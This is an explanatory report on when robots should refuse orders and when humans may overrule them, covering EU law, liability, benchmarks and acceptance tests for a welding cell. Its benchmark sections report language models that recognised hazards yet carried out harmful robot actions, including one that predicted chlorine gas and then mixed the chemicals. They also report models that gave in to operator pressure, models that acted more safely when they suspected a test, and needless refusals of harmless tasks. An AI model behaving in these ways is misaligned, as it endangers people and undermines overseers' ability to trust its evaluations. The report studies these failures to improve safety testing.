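Slavkovik and colleagues want anyone who overrules a robot's safety refusal to show their authority and accept liability. In a factory, a personal card or key can show authority, but a code known to the whole shift proves very little. The permission should cover a single order. Otherwise someone will leave the key in the panel, and later refusals will have no effect.

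Authority also can't replace knowledge, since a plant manager may have permission to do anything in the factory but not know who is behind the fixture. If the robot refuses because of a fact, it should require evidence, as the inspection button does. If it refuses because of a priority, such as cleaning the gun before the next weld, a person with authority can overrule it without evidence.

A supervisor's experience may mislead him. In the earlier cost example, a single cell with the best detector had one justified refusal in about 28 years. A supervisor who overruled every refusal could therefore work a whole career without an accident and conclude that the robot was always wrong. If supervisors did the same at a carmaker with 1,000 such cells, about 36 people a year would be injured.

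Accepting liability is the weaker of the two conditions. A button marked "I accept responsibility" may make the operator pause, and it records his name. But it doesn't protect the worker, and it has little effect on who compensates the worker for an injury.

### What the Machinery Regulation says about starting and stopping

European law already bars people from overruling a robot in some cases. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines that companies sell or put into service. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone. If that isn't possible, the control system must prevent the machine from starting while anyone is there. The manufacturer may rely on a warning signal, with time for people to get out, only if neither is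 possible.

In the welding cell, a scanner can cover the hidden part of the floor, so the control system has to block the start. A button on the outside panel that let the operator override the block would defeat this requirement.

A robot may refuse an order to start, but nothing may prevent it from stopping once someone has given a stop command. Stop controls take priority over start controls, and the emergency stop must work in every operating mode.

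An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it doesn't have to freeze every motor at once. It may trigger protective movements, so a robot can back away from a hand it has clamped or keep its gripper shut on a load. The manufacturer has to design these movements as part of the stop. A robot that delayed a stop because it ranked its task higher would break the rule.

The Regulation also bars the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules if the change could create a hazard. Suppose the robot keeps refusing to start because of a toolbox behind the fixture. If an operator raises the scanner's minimum object size from 30 cm to 60 cm, the scanner will ignore the toolbox, but it will also ignore a crouching worker with a small outline. Unlike a single overrule, the new setting affects every later start without anyone having to decide again.

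### Extra duties for machines that learn or work alone

For machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy, the European Union's Machinery Regulation adds four duties that affect overrides:

- The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
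- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

The message on the welding cell's panel already gives a reason and a next step, which a red lamp would not. The duty to communicate also covers planned actions, so a robot should announce any unusual movement beforehand. For example, if an arm is about to lower its load onto a stand because someone has cancelled the job, the people near the stand need to know first.

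The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Image software that keeps learning from new pictures in the factory clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether software that a supplier trained once and then froze does. This matters for line 3 of the welding cell's refusal rule, which lets image software permit a start. If a safety system has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, the manufacturer can't assess it alone and needs an independent body. A manufacturer who wants to keep line 3 should settle with such a body whether the software qualifies before building the cell.

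The strictest rules on overruling concern autonomous mobile machines, such as a driverless truck that carries parts between cells. A remote supervisor may only stop the truck, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. Even these actions are allowed only while the supervisor can see the truck's working area, directly or through cameras, and the truck's protective devices are working. Read literally, these conditions would also block a remote stop when a camera fails. This is almost certainly not the intention, since nothing may prevent a stop once someone has commanded it.

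The truck's control system must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor orders an action. If the supervisor orders the truck to start while its scanner detects a person in front, the truck must not move. This legal requirement matches Slavkovik and colleagues' position that nobody may reverse a refusal that protects someone else.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and overrides that move the machine

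A duty to keep a machine correctable does little good if people lack the time or strength to correct it. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it shortly after take-off on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

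The pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it could activate again five seconds after they released the switch. The second crew cut power to the motor MCAS was using, as the procedure required, but then struggled to turn the manual wheel while the plane was flying fast. Before the first crash, Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual. It later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show too steep an angle, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

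A refusal to start is much less dangerous than this. The welding robot keeps its brakes on, so a faulty sensor stops production but doesn't push the arm into anyone, and the operator has time to find out what is wrong. People need a fast way to intervene when the override moves the machine, such as when an arm backs away from an obstacle or a humanoid crouches. Boeing's three changes would suit such overrides. A robot arm could require two sensors to agree before it backs off, back off only once, and use so little force that a person could hold it still.

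### A warehouse robot that breaks through its fence

Mirsky gives a more extreme example of an override that moves the machine. An autonomous robot manages stock inside a fenced warehouse, and supervisors can redirect it. She suggests that if a fire started, the robot might break through the fence and leave the site to carry explosive materials away. On her scale, this is level 4 disobedience, where the robot already has full autonomy within constraints and can disobey only by breaking them. In a milder version, the robot takes a route through a restricted safety zone during an emergency.

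If the robot's behaviour is self-evolving, breaking the fence violates the task-space rule, which has no exception for emergencies. The milder version also violates it unless the manufacturer included the restricted zone in the robot's movement space.

The case for breaking the rule is that its author may not have imagined the fire. If the explosives stay, they may kill people who are still leaving the building, and a fence matters very little in comparison. A supervisor may not be able to help, because smoke can block the cameras and he isn't allowed to move the robot remotely without a view of the area. A person strong enough to carry the explosives out might well do it and receive praise.

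However, the area outside the fence may be full of evacuated workers and arriving firefighters, who don't expect a robot carrying explosives. Nobody has tested how the robot drives there. Mirsky also warns that people could defeat a robot's safeguards by exploiting its capacity to disobey. Here, someone who wanted the explosives could hold a smoking rag under a detector and wait outside for the robot.

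False alarms are a problem even without a thief. Suppose that in a real fire, the explosives have a 20% chance of killing ten people if the robot leaves them in place, and a 5% chance of killing two if it carries them out. Moving them then saves 1.9 lives on average. In a false alarm, leaving them in place is harmless, but carrying them out still has a 1% chance of killing two people, which loses 0.02 lives on average. With these invented figures, a robot that moves the explosives at every alarm does more harm than good if there are more than 95 false alarms for every real fire.

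A factory can get most of the benefit without giving the robot this discretion. The manufacturer could define a guarded corridor from the explosives store to a bunker and make it part of the movement space from the start. The robot would use the corridor only if a smoke detector and a heat detector both triggered, and it would stop if anyone was in the way. Engineers could test this fixed response, and firefighters could learn about it beforehand. It would also meet Mirsky's own conditions that designers clearly define where an AI system may act autonomously and keep ultimate control over it. Storing the explosives in the bunker would be even better.

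### When the rules apply, and what happened to the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation will replace the old Directive on 20 January 2027, but companies may still sell machines that were lawfully on the market before then. The Regulation and a 2026 amendment to it will also apply in Northern Ireland, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

The amendment concerns machines with artificial intelligence, which would otherwise have come under two sets of detailed rules. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including some AI safety components in machines. Under the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, these duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also delayed the high-risk duties for other systems, to 2 December 2027 for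 uses listed in the AI Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI in other regulated products.

Until the new requirements and their standards exist, Articles 2 and 3 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* allow manufacturers to presume that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements if they follow standards written for the AI Act. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, but this will depend on what the Commission writes.

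This change nearly ended the negotiations. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted to exempt all such regulated products from the AI Act because existing laws already covered them. The European Trade Union Confederation opposes the outcome, arguing in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that workers will lack AI-specific legal protection until the new requirements arrive.

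The unions overstate the gap somewhat, since the Machinery Regulation already limits the movement space of learning machines and requires records of their safety decisions. But it has no detailed rules on training data, for example. The unions are also right to worry about records. In their example, an AI braking system on a forklift fails to recognise a pedestrian, and neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out why. The required records would not necessarily help the driver or the representative, because the Regulation requires the data only for authorities checking whether the machine complies.

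The Commission will also have to deal with a conflict between human oversight and worker safety. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which can include the ability to disregard or reverse a system's decisions. In the welding cell, a literal application of this rule could let an operator reverse the finding that a person is behind the fixture. The new requirements should allow a person to reverse a decision to start the arm, but not a decision to keep it still while someone may be in danger.

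### Who pays if the robot obeys, refuses or is overruled

In the European Union, an injured worker may be able to claim compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The worker has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, so the supplier of defective image software can be liable along with the manufacturer of the cell. As under the Machinery Regulation, a carmaker that builds its own cell counts as the manufacturer.

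US law divides liability differently. Injured employees usually receive workers' compensation from their employer's insurance without having to prove fault, and in return they usually can't sue the employer for negligence. They can still sue the robot's manufacturer under state product liability law, as Robert Williams's family did when they sued Litton. OSHA can separately fine the employer, but not the operator, for violations such as letting people work inside a robot cell without locking out the power.

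| What happens | EU Product Liability Directive | US workplace law |
|---|---|---|
| The robot obeys a start order and hits a worker | The manufacturer pays if a defect caused the injury | Workers' compensation pays, and the worker can sue the manufacturer over a defect |
| The robot refuses a harmless order | The factory can't claim for lost production | The factory has to rely on its contract with the supplier |
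| The robot stops and this injures someone | The same test applies as for obedience | The same rules apply as for obedience |
| Someone overrules the robot and it hits a colleague | The manufacturer still owes full compensation if a defect contributed | Workers' compensation pays, and the manufacturer may blame the employer |
| Someone overrules the robot and it hits him | A court may reduce or reject his claim | Workers' compensation usually pays, but he may recover less from the manufacturer |

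In Europe, manufacturers have a poor defence if they argue only that the robot followed its orders. Courts presume that a product is defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question. If a welding robot starts up and injures a worker because no scanner covered the part of the floor hidden from view, the worker can cite the rule against starting while someone is in the danger zone, and the manufacturer would then have to rebut the presumption.

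A needless refusal costs the manufacturer nothing under the Directive, which compensates only people and excludes property they use purely for work. A manufacturer that considered only this law would make its robot refuse too often. Buyers can correct for this by setting a maximum rate of needless refusals in the purchase contract. A court deciding whether the robot was defective may also consider whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that needless refusals would lead workers to bypass the robot's checks.

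The Directive and the law in some US states differ most when someone overrules the robot. Under the Directive, a third party's act doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Suppose an operator overrules a robot's correct refusal, the resulting injury to a worker costs €2 million, and a court finds the robot defective because anyone could overrule it with one button. The manufacturer owes the worker the full €2 million and can then try to recover part of it from others under national law. In some US states, a jury can instead assign part of the fault to the employer, and the manufacturer pays only its own share. If that share were 40%, it would pay €800,000.

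An operator who accepts liability by pressing the button doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured worker. The Directive doesn't let a contract limit that liability, and the worker never agreed to any contract. The manufacturer might try to recover the money from the operator, but few operators have €2 million. A manufacturer can protect itself better by providing no way to overrule a refusal that protects other people.

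A factory that adds its own overrule button takes on a similar risk. It can become liable as the manufacturer if the change is substantial, for example if the button creates a new hazard that requires extra protective devices and changes to the safety controls. In the United States, the button could also help OSHA show that the employer knew about the danger.

The date of sale decides which European rules apply. The 1985 directive still covers older robots, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the old and new rules will both apply for about ten years. Member states must also write the new rules into national law, and their progress is uneven. Germany published its act on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by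 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

In any country, a lawsuit will probably depend on the robot's records. Under the Directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the worker has made a plausible case, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. A&O Shearman adds that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers. A log of 40 overruled refusals in the month before an accident would be strong evidence that the manufacturer or the factory should have expected the accident.

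The log should record each refusal, the sensor readings behind it, and the name of anyone who overruled it. The Machinery Regulation's one-year minimum for storing records of safety decisions is too short to cover liability claims. An injured worker has three years to sue from when he knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable, normally within an overall limit of ten years. A factory that deletes its records after one year may lose the only proof that its robot refused the order.

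## Testing the robot's refusals and how workers respond

A purchase contract can limit needless refusals only if the factory can count them. A test that counted only needless refusals would favour a robot that never refuses, so the test has to measure several things together.

### What to measure

The most important number is the share of harmful orders that the robot carries out. A robot that refused everything would score perfectly on this measure, so testers also need the share of safe orders that it refuses. They should report the two separately, because a dangerous robot can still get a high combined score. If one order in 1,000 is harmful, a robot that always obeys makes the right decision 99.9% of the time.

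A test should also show whether the robot refuses more often as the real risk rises. If it refuses 5% of orders at every level of risk, its refusals don't depend on the danger.

Finally, testers need to watch what workers do after the robot refuses. In the welding cell, the refusal is useful if the worker goes in and inspects the floor, but a worker who covers the scanner with tape leaves the next person with no protection.

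### A simulated robot with seven possible responses

Dmytro Kuzmenko and Nadiya Shvai combined these measures in the Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark, which they released in December 2025 with *When Robots Say No*. It is a simulation in which a person gives a robot a series of orders, some safe and some risky. The robot can respond in seven ways:

1. Obey.
2. Refuse without a reason.
3. Refuse and explain.
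4. Refuse and explain with empathy, for example by expressing worry that someone could get hurt.
5. Refuse and explain constructively, by adding a safer alternative.
6. Ask for clarification.
7. Propose an alternative without refusing first.

The robot receives an estimate of an order's true risk that contains random error, and asking for clarification halves the typical size of that error. Suppose an order has a true risk of 0.4, the robot refuses above 0.5, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.4. The robot will then wrongly refuse about 40% of the time. One question reduces this to 31%, and two more halvings of the error would reduce it to about 2%.

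The simulated person has a level of trust in the robot and a mood, and both affect the refusal threshold τ:

τ = τ₀ + c_trust(1 − trust) + c_val(1 − v)

Here τ₀ is normally 0.5, v is how positive the person feels, and the two constants c depend on the person's character. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust or a bad mood makes the robot more likely to refuse. But with positive constants, the formula raises the threshold in those cases, so a robot that refuses only above the threshold would refuse less often. The benchmark also uses τ to judge whether a refusal was justified, so the same refusal can count as right with one person and wrong with another. A factory shouldn't copy this, because the worker behind the fixture is in the same danger whatever the operator's mood.

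### Results in familiar and changed conditions

A robot that obeyed every order had an unsafe compliance rate of 70.2%. The rate was 25.8% for a robot that refused whenever the estimated risk was above a fixed threshold. Two more complex rules, one that accounted for trust and mood and one based on a survey, did about as well, at 25.9% and 24.9%.

Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained four policies by trial and error with rewards, using variants of a standard method called PPO. The first was the plain version, and the second had a memory. The third, called masked, had a filter that blocked obedience when the risk was high. The fourth, called Lagrangian, had a limit on how many safety violations it could cause. They tested all four with the kinds of people used in training, then with three new kinds and with deliberate changes, such as noisier risk estimates or a distrustful user.

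| Trained policy | Unsafe compliance, familiar → changed | Refusals per episode, familiar → changed | Trust (0 to 1), familiar → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.7% → 9.9% | 14.2 → 27.9 | 0.94 → 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% → 11.4% | 16.6 → 25.5 | 0.97 → 0.56 |
| Masked | 1.3% → 8.3% | 15.6 → 31.2 | 0.99 → 0.58 |
| Lagrangian | 1.5% → 8.9% | 16.9 → 30.1 | 0.97 → 0.46 |

Every policy became less safe under changed conditions, even though it refused far more often. A factory that tested its robot only in its training conditions would have missed both problems.

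The masked policy still had an unsafe compliance rate of 1.3% in familiar conditions and 8.3% in changed ones, although masking eliminates unsafe compliance according to the abstract. One likely reason is that masking lets some dangerous orders through when the risk estimate is too low.

The unsafe compliance rate also understates how often the robots obeyed risky orders, because it counts an obeyed order only if harm followed. The robot that always obeyed carried out 100% of the risky orders, yet its rate was 70.2%. If about 70% of obeyed risky orders cause harm, the robot with the fixed threshold, whose rate was 25.8%, must have obeyed about 37% of them. An acceptance test should count every risky order that the robot obeys, whether or not harm follows.

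In a separate comparison, a trained policy had an unsafe rate of only 0.5%, but it produced about four needless refusals per episode, compared with about one for the fixed threshold. The trained policy produced 19.2 refusals per episode, of which 78% were justified, while the threshold produced 10.6, of which 91% were justified.

The trained policy's refusals hardly lowered the simulated person's trust, which averaged 0.98, compared with 0.26 under the fixed threshold. But the benchmark's formula raises trust after safe outcomes and explanations and lowers it after violations, with no deduction for a needless refusal, so a robot could gain trust by refusing harmless orders and explaining itself each time. Real operators with a production target would probably react differently.

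Refusals rose with risk. In familiar conditions, the rank correlation between risk level and refusal rate was about 0.93 to 0.95 for the four policies. A correlation of 1 means that the refusal rate rises at every step in risk. It measures only the order of the rates, so a robot that refused 1% of the safest orders, 2% of slightly riskier ones and 10% of the most dangerous would score 1 while still obeying 90% of the most dangerous orders.

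When Kuzmenko and Shvai stopped the plain policy from asking questions or proposing alternatives, its unsafe rate rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its refusals that were justified with the share of warranted refusals it made, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. A robot that can only obey or refuse has to guess when it is unsure, whereas the welding robot can ask for an inspection.

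### What 54 people thought of the refusals

In the survey, 54 people read ten short scenes in which someone gave a robot a risky order in a place such as a hospital, laboratory or warehouse. For each scene, each person saw one randomly chosen response from the robot. Their trust in the robot, rated from 1 to 7, averaged 2.84 when it obeyed, 6.11 when it refused with empathy and 6.20 when it refused constructively. They judged the constructive refusals safest.

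These ratings are weak evidence about factory workers. The respondents had a mean age of 22, most lived in Ukraine, and only about 41% had any experience with robotics. They also only read about the robot and never had to wait because it refused an order. More importantly, every order in the survey was clearly risky, so every refusal was justified. The survey doesn't show how people feel about a robot that repeatedly refuses harmless orders during a shift, or one that refuses without giving a reason.

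### The ASIMOV benchmark and its later versions

Several groups have tested whether the language models that direct robots recognise unsafe instructions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests models on dangerous situations. The benchmark's developers also used it to improve "constitutions", sets of safety rules in ordinary language.

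ASIMOV-2.0 tested three abilities: judging from text, images or video how badly someone could be injured, obeying a particular robot's physical limits, and noticing a danger as it develops in a video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model of 2025 broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together.

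A further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 and tests a model that supervises another model's movements. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists what the supervisor must do: refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when a person comes too close or hardware fails, block tasks the other model probably can't do, and ask a person for help when an instruction is unclear. These requirements are much closer to a factory's needs than a quiz about hazards. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the benchmark along with a supervising model, Gemini Robotics ER 2.

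*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work by itself once the area is clear. In a welding cell, resuming automatically would be a fault, because a worker who has left the camera's view may still be within the robot's reach. The model's error in locating the moment of an event in a video averaged 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels almost a metre in that time.

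The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, appeared in November 2026 and tests whether someone can trick a robot with an order that disguises an unsafe request. Infobae reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attempts, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and says the benchmark has 1,500 prompts. On that many prompts, Gemini 4 Argon would still fail about 8 times by Infobae's figure and 18 times by UA.News', and a person who wants to trick a robot can keep trying until an attempt works.

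Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use Google's earlier model for safety-critical work, including any work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

### Models that refuse in text and obey as robots

A model that recognises a dangerous order in a written test may still carry it out when it controls a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave models five harmful tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. Six models refused 72% of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text. When the same models directed the gripper of a real two-armed robot, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every text request but none of the orders on the real robot.

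The transcripts suggest several causes. Often the model failed to recognise the object. Sometimes it recognised the object but didn't work out the consequence. In the 174 runs where a model put the can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. Some models understood the consequence and went ahead anyway. Models also seldom reconsidered. Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started moving, and in 11 of those, the first camera image had already shown the warning sign.

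In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) argues that the control software never prompts the model to decide whether it should act. He had GPT-6 Astra control a small arm with orders such as putting a knife in a toy basket. Astra tried to carry out the orders in all 15 trials and succeeded in four. The software's only option for quitting was meant for goals the robot couldn't achieve, and Astra used it only when it had trouble with the movement.

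Grover then showed Astra the starting images from the same trials and asked whether it would carry out the order. It said no to all 15 harmful orders and yes to all 15 harmless ones. Asking one question before the first movement takes little effort, and the result suggests that any robot directed by a language model should do it. But Grover tested this with recorded images, not in a working control loop, and a question asked only at the start can't catch a hazard that appears later. The sample was also very small. Grover calculated that a check that made no mistakes in 15 trials could still be wrong up to 20% of the time.

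The largest of these tests, in *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), separates several kinds of error. It gave six models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the order sounds harmless but the scene contains a hazard. In one task, someone asks the robot to put anything that needs cooling in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture that must not go there. Each task also had a harmless version, and ten had a version with a safe way to do the job. The models either answered questions about the scene or controlled a simulated arm, with the same information in both cases.

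| Model | Harmful orders carried out, chat | Harmful orders carried out, simulated arm | Harmless tasks left unfinished as a controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% | 9–12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11–31% in every setting | 11–31% in every setting | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10% or less | 10% or less | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10% or less | 10% or less | 28% |

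DeepSeek's model was among the safest in chat but among the most dangerous as a robot controller, so a written test would have badly misled a buyer. The GPT models were safe in both roles but left many harmless tasks unfinished. The simulator caused some of these failures, since 37% of unfinished harmless tasks across all models followed a failed movement.

In 73% of the unsafe runs, the model identified the hazard before acting and acted anyway. One model predicted that mixing the contents of two bottles would release chlorine gas, then poured them together and recorded the gas in its report afterwards.

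Astra behaved very differently for Grover than for Alt, although both used the same control software. This may be partly because Alt's version let the model speak to the operator or stop, and partly because the robots and tasks differed. A factory should therefore test the model with its control software and the exact list of actions it can choose from, including a way to refuse.

### When the operator insists

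Alt also had a scripted operator object up to three times whenever a model declined a harmful order. The operator first offered reassurance, then claimed authority, and finally complained about the cost and repeated the order. None of these objections included new evidence about the hazard. Models that had refused gave way in 10% of chat runs and 22% of runs in which they controlled the robot. In about three quarters of those cases, they gave way at the initial reassurance. The GPT models did not give way in any of their 1,131 runs.

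A test has to continue after the first refusal. As a controller, Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original harmful order in only 2 of 220 runs, but in another 54 it refused at first and then gave in when pressed. Stopping at the first refusal would have put its failure rate at about 1% instead of 25%.

Alt suggests that a person who overrides a refusal should at least have to name the specific hazard. That would prevent some thoughtless overrides, but an operator can name a hazard and still be wrong about whether it is there. The welding robot's refusal rule avoids this problem by ignoring the operator's word.

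The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. Alt found signs of suspicion in 6% of the control runs where the model's reasoning was visible, and DeepSeek's model acted unsafely less often when it was suspicious. To reduce suspicion, Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each hazard. A factory can do the same by mixing its test orders into normal work.

### How people respond to protest and to the wording of a refusal

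Some people also change their minds when a robot objects. In their Scientific American article, Briggs and Scheutz described an experiment in which volunteers told a small humanoid robot to knock down three towers of cans. The robot had just built one of the towers and acted proud of it. When the robot obeyed silently, every volunteer had it destroy that tower. When it protested, and finally knelt and made sobbing noises, 12 of 23 volunteers left the tower standing.

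The protest worked even though the tower was worthless and nobody was in danger. A factory robot that pleaded with its operator might get more of its refusals accepted, but pleading would work as well for needless refusals as for justified ones. Operators would also learn that the pleading was a trick. It is safer for the robot to give a reason that they can check.

The strength of the robot's wording also matters. Jackson, Wen and Williams, in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), tested robots that refused improper commands mildly or harshly. When the wording didn't match the seriousness of the command, people found the robot too polite, too direct or too harsh, and liked it less. In the welding cell, "Start refused. Object behind fixture" should sound more urgent than a message that the welding gun needs cleaning. If every message comes with the same red light and horn, workers can't tell which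 ones mean someone's life may be in danger.

### People who trust a faulty robot

Some people trust a robot far more than its record justifies. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 people, including those who had just seen the robot make mistakes, followed it instead of going back to the door they had come in through. In a small follow-up, the robot pointed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most still didn't leave the way they had come in.

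A fire alarm in an unfamiliar building is a special case, and experienced welders know their cell much better than these volunteers knew the corridor. Still, the study shows a danger that tests of refusals can miss. Once a robot is known for refusing to start when someone is inside the cell, the operator may take the fact that it starts as proof that the cell is empty. He may then stop checking the cell himself, which leaves the scanner to detect every person.

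High trust is therefore not a goal in itself. Kuzmenko and Shvai set the balanced level of trust in their benchmark at about 0.7, plus or minus 0.1. In familiar conditions, the simulated people's trust in robots running the trained policies reached 0.94 to 0.99, which is too high by that standard.

### Why workers defeat safeguards

Workers can also trust a safety device too little, or find it in their way. In 2006, HVBG, then the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers for industry, published a survey on how often people bypass the protective devices on metalworking machines. Safety specialists and others who knew the machines estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the devices, permanently or temporarily. For example, a worker might tape a spare magnet to a gate switch so that it always registers the gate as shut.

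The reasons were mostly practical. Without the device, the work went faster or the worker could see better, and some machines had no suitable mode for setting up or finding faults. The figures are old estimates and don't concern robots that refuse orders, but the reasons would apply equally to a robot that often stops a line unnecessarily.

A sensitive detector can make a plant less safe if its needless refusals lead workers to bypass it. For example, a detector might catch 99% of dangerous starts when in use, but refuse needlessly so often that workers bypass it 37% of the time. It would then catch only 0.99 × 0.63 = 62% of dangerous starts overall. A cruder detector that catches 90% and gives workers no reason to bypass it would be much better. The sensitive detector is better only if workers bypass it less than about 9% of the time.

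After a needless refusal, someone also has to enter the cell to inspect it, about once a day with the worst detector in the earlier cost example. The inspector could trip, or be inside when somebody else makes a mistake. After finding the floor empty a hundred times, the inspector will probably look less carefully.

Punishing people for bypassing a safeguard doesn't remove their reason for doing it. Before installation, an engineer can list every task in the cell, including cleaning and fault-finding, and ask whether a worker would find each one quicker or easier with the scanner disabled. If so, the cell needs a better way to do that task, such as a reduced-speed mode.

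### An acceptance test for the welding cell

The factory should test the refusal rule before the cell goes into production. In most trials, a technician locks out the arm's power, and the equipment records only whether the controller would have started the arm. Real people can then crouch behind the fixture without risk, which matters because image software may respond differently to a dummy. The factory should then run a smaller number of trials with a powered arm and a dummy to check that the refusal keeps the brakes on.

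| Staged case | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The floor is empty | Start |
| A glove or a flat jacket lies behind the fixture, and nothing moves for ten seconds | Start |
| A person crouches, kneels or lies there, in varied clothes and light | Refuse |
| A person kneels behind the parts trolley, hidden from the camera | Refuse |
| A jacket covers part of a person | Refuse |
| Someone unplugs the scanner or covers its window | Refuse |
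| The start order comes from the line's computer while a person is inside | Refuse |
| The operator presses start ten times while a person is inside | Refuse every time |
| A person leaves after a refusal, and nobody gives a new order | Stay still |

Some of these cases need only a few repetitions. The controller follows fixed logic when it refuses to run because the scanner is unplugged, so ten trials will show whether it is wired and programmed correctly. Tests of whether the software recognises a person need many more, because it can succeed a thousand times and still fail on an unusual posture.

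The number of trials for recognition depends on the failure rate that the supplier claims. If the robot wrongly starts with probability p when a person is present, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% for a robot that only just misses the claimed rate:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials if no failure is allowed | Trials if one failure is allowed |
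|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 |

At one trial a minute, 3,000 trials take 50 hours, or a little over six shifts. A good robot with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in those trials. Allowing one failure in 4,750 trials reduces the chance of rejecting that robot to about 8%, with the same protection against accepting a bad one.

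The factory must choose between these plans before the first trial. A supplier whose robot fails 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a single test with no failures, but a 40% chance if it can repeat the test ten times and submit the best result. The count should restart at zero after any change to the software.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand trials with the same man crouching in the same place under the same lamp mostly test one situation. Testers should randomize the person's position, posture, clothing and lighting for each trial. Random trials will seldom include a person completely hidden by a trolley, so testers have to run the staged cases in the table separately and allow no failures in any of them.

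Measuring the rate of needless refusals takes a longer count, which the factory can do during production. It first runs the cell without line 3 of the refusal rule, so the robot refuses whenever anything is on the hidden floor, and someone then inspects it. The image software runs in the background, and the factory compares its logged answers with what the inspector found. At 1,440 start orders a day, the factory collects about 30,000 orders in three weeks. If none of them would have caused a needless refusal, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000, which was the break-even point in the earlier cost example.

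During the same weeks, a safety officer tests the workers by occasionally leaving a bright red block behind the fixture without telling the shift. Anyone who inspects the floor should report the block. A worker who presses the green button without mentioning it hasn't looked. If a colleague had been there instead of the block, the arm would have started. If workers report all of 30 such blocks, probably fewer than 10% of inspections are careless. The officer should also look for tape on the scanner, magnets on the gate switch and a key left in the panel.

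In the trials with a live arm, testers should score the whole run, not just how it ended. An arm that twitches towards the dummy before its brakes close has failed, even if it never touches the dummy. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports tests in which robot controllers completed more than 90% of their tasks but did something unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs.

The cell fails if any of the following happens:

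- The controller permits a start with a person inside, in any staged case or more often than the chosen plan allows in the random trials.
- The arm moves after a refusal without a new order.
- The rate of needless refusals is above the limit in the contract.
- Workers skip inspections or bypass a sensor.

If only the recognition trials fail, the factory can delete line 3 and accept more inspections. If workers are bypassing the scanner, better image software may help by reducing the refusals that annoy them. But the factory should first ask them what the scanner stops them from doing.
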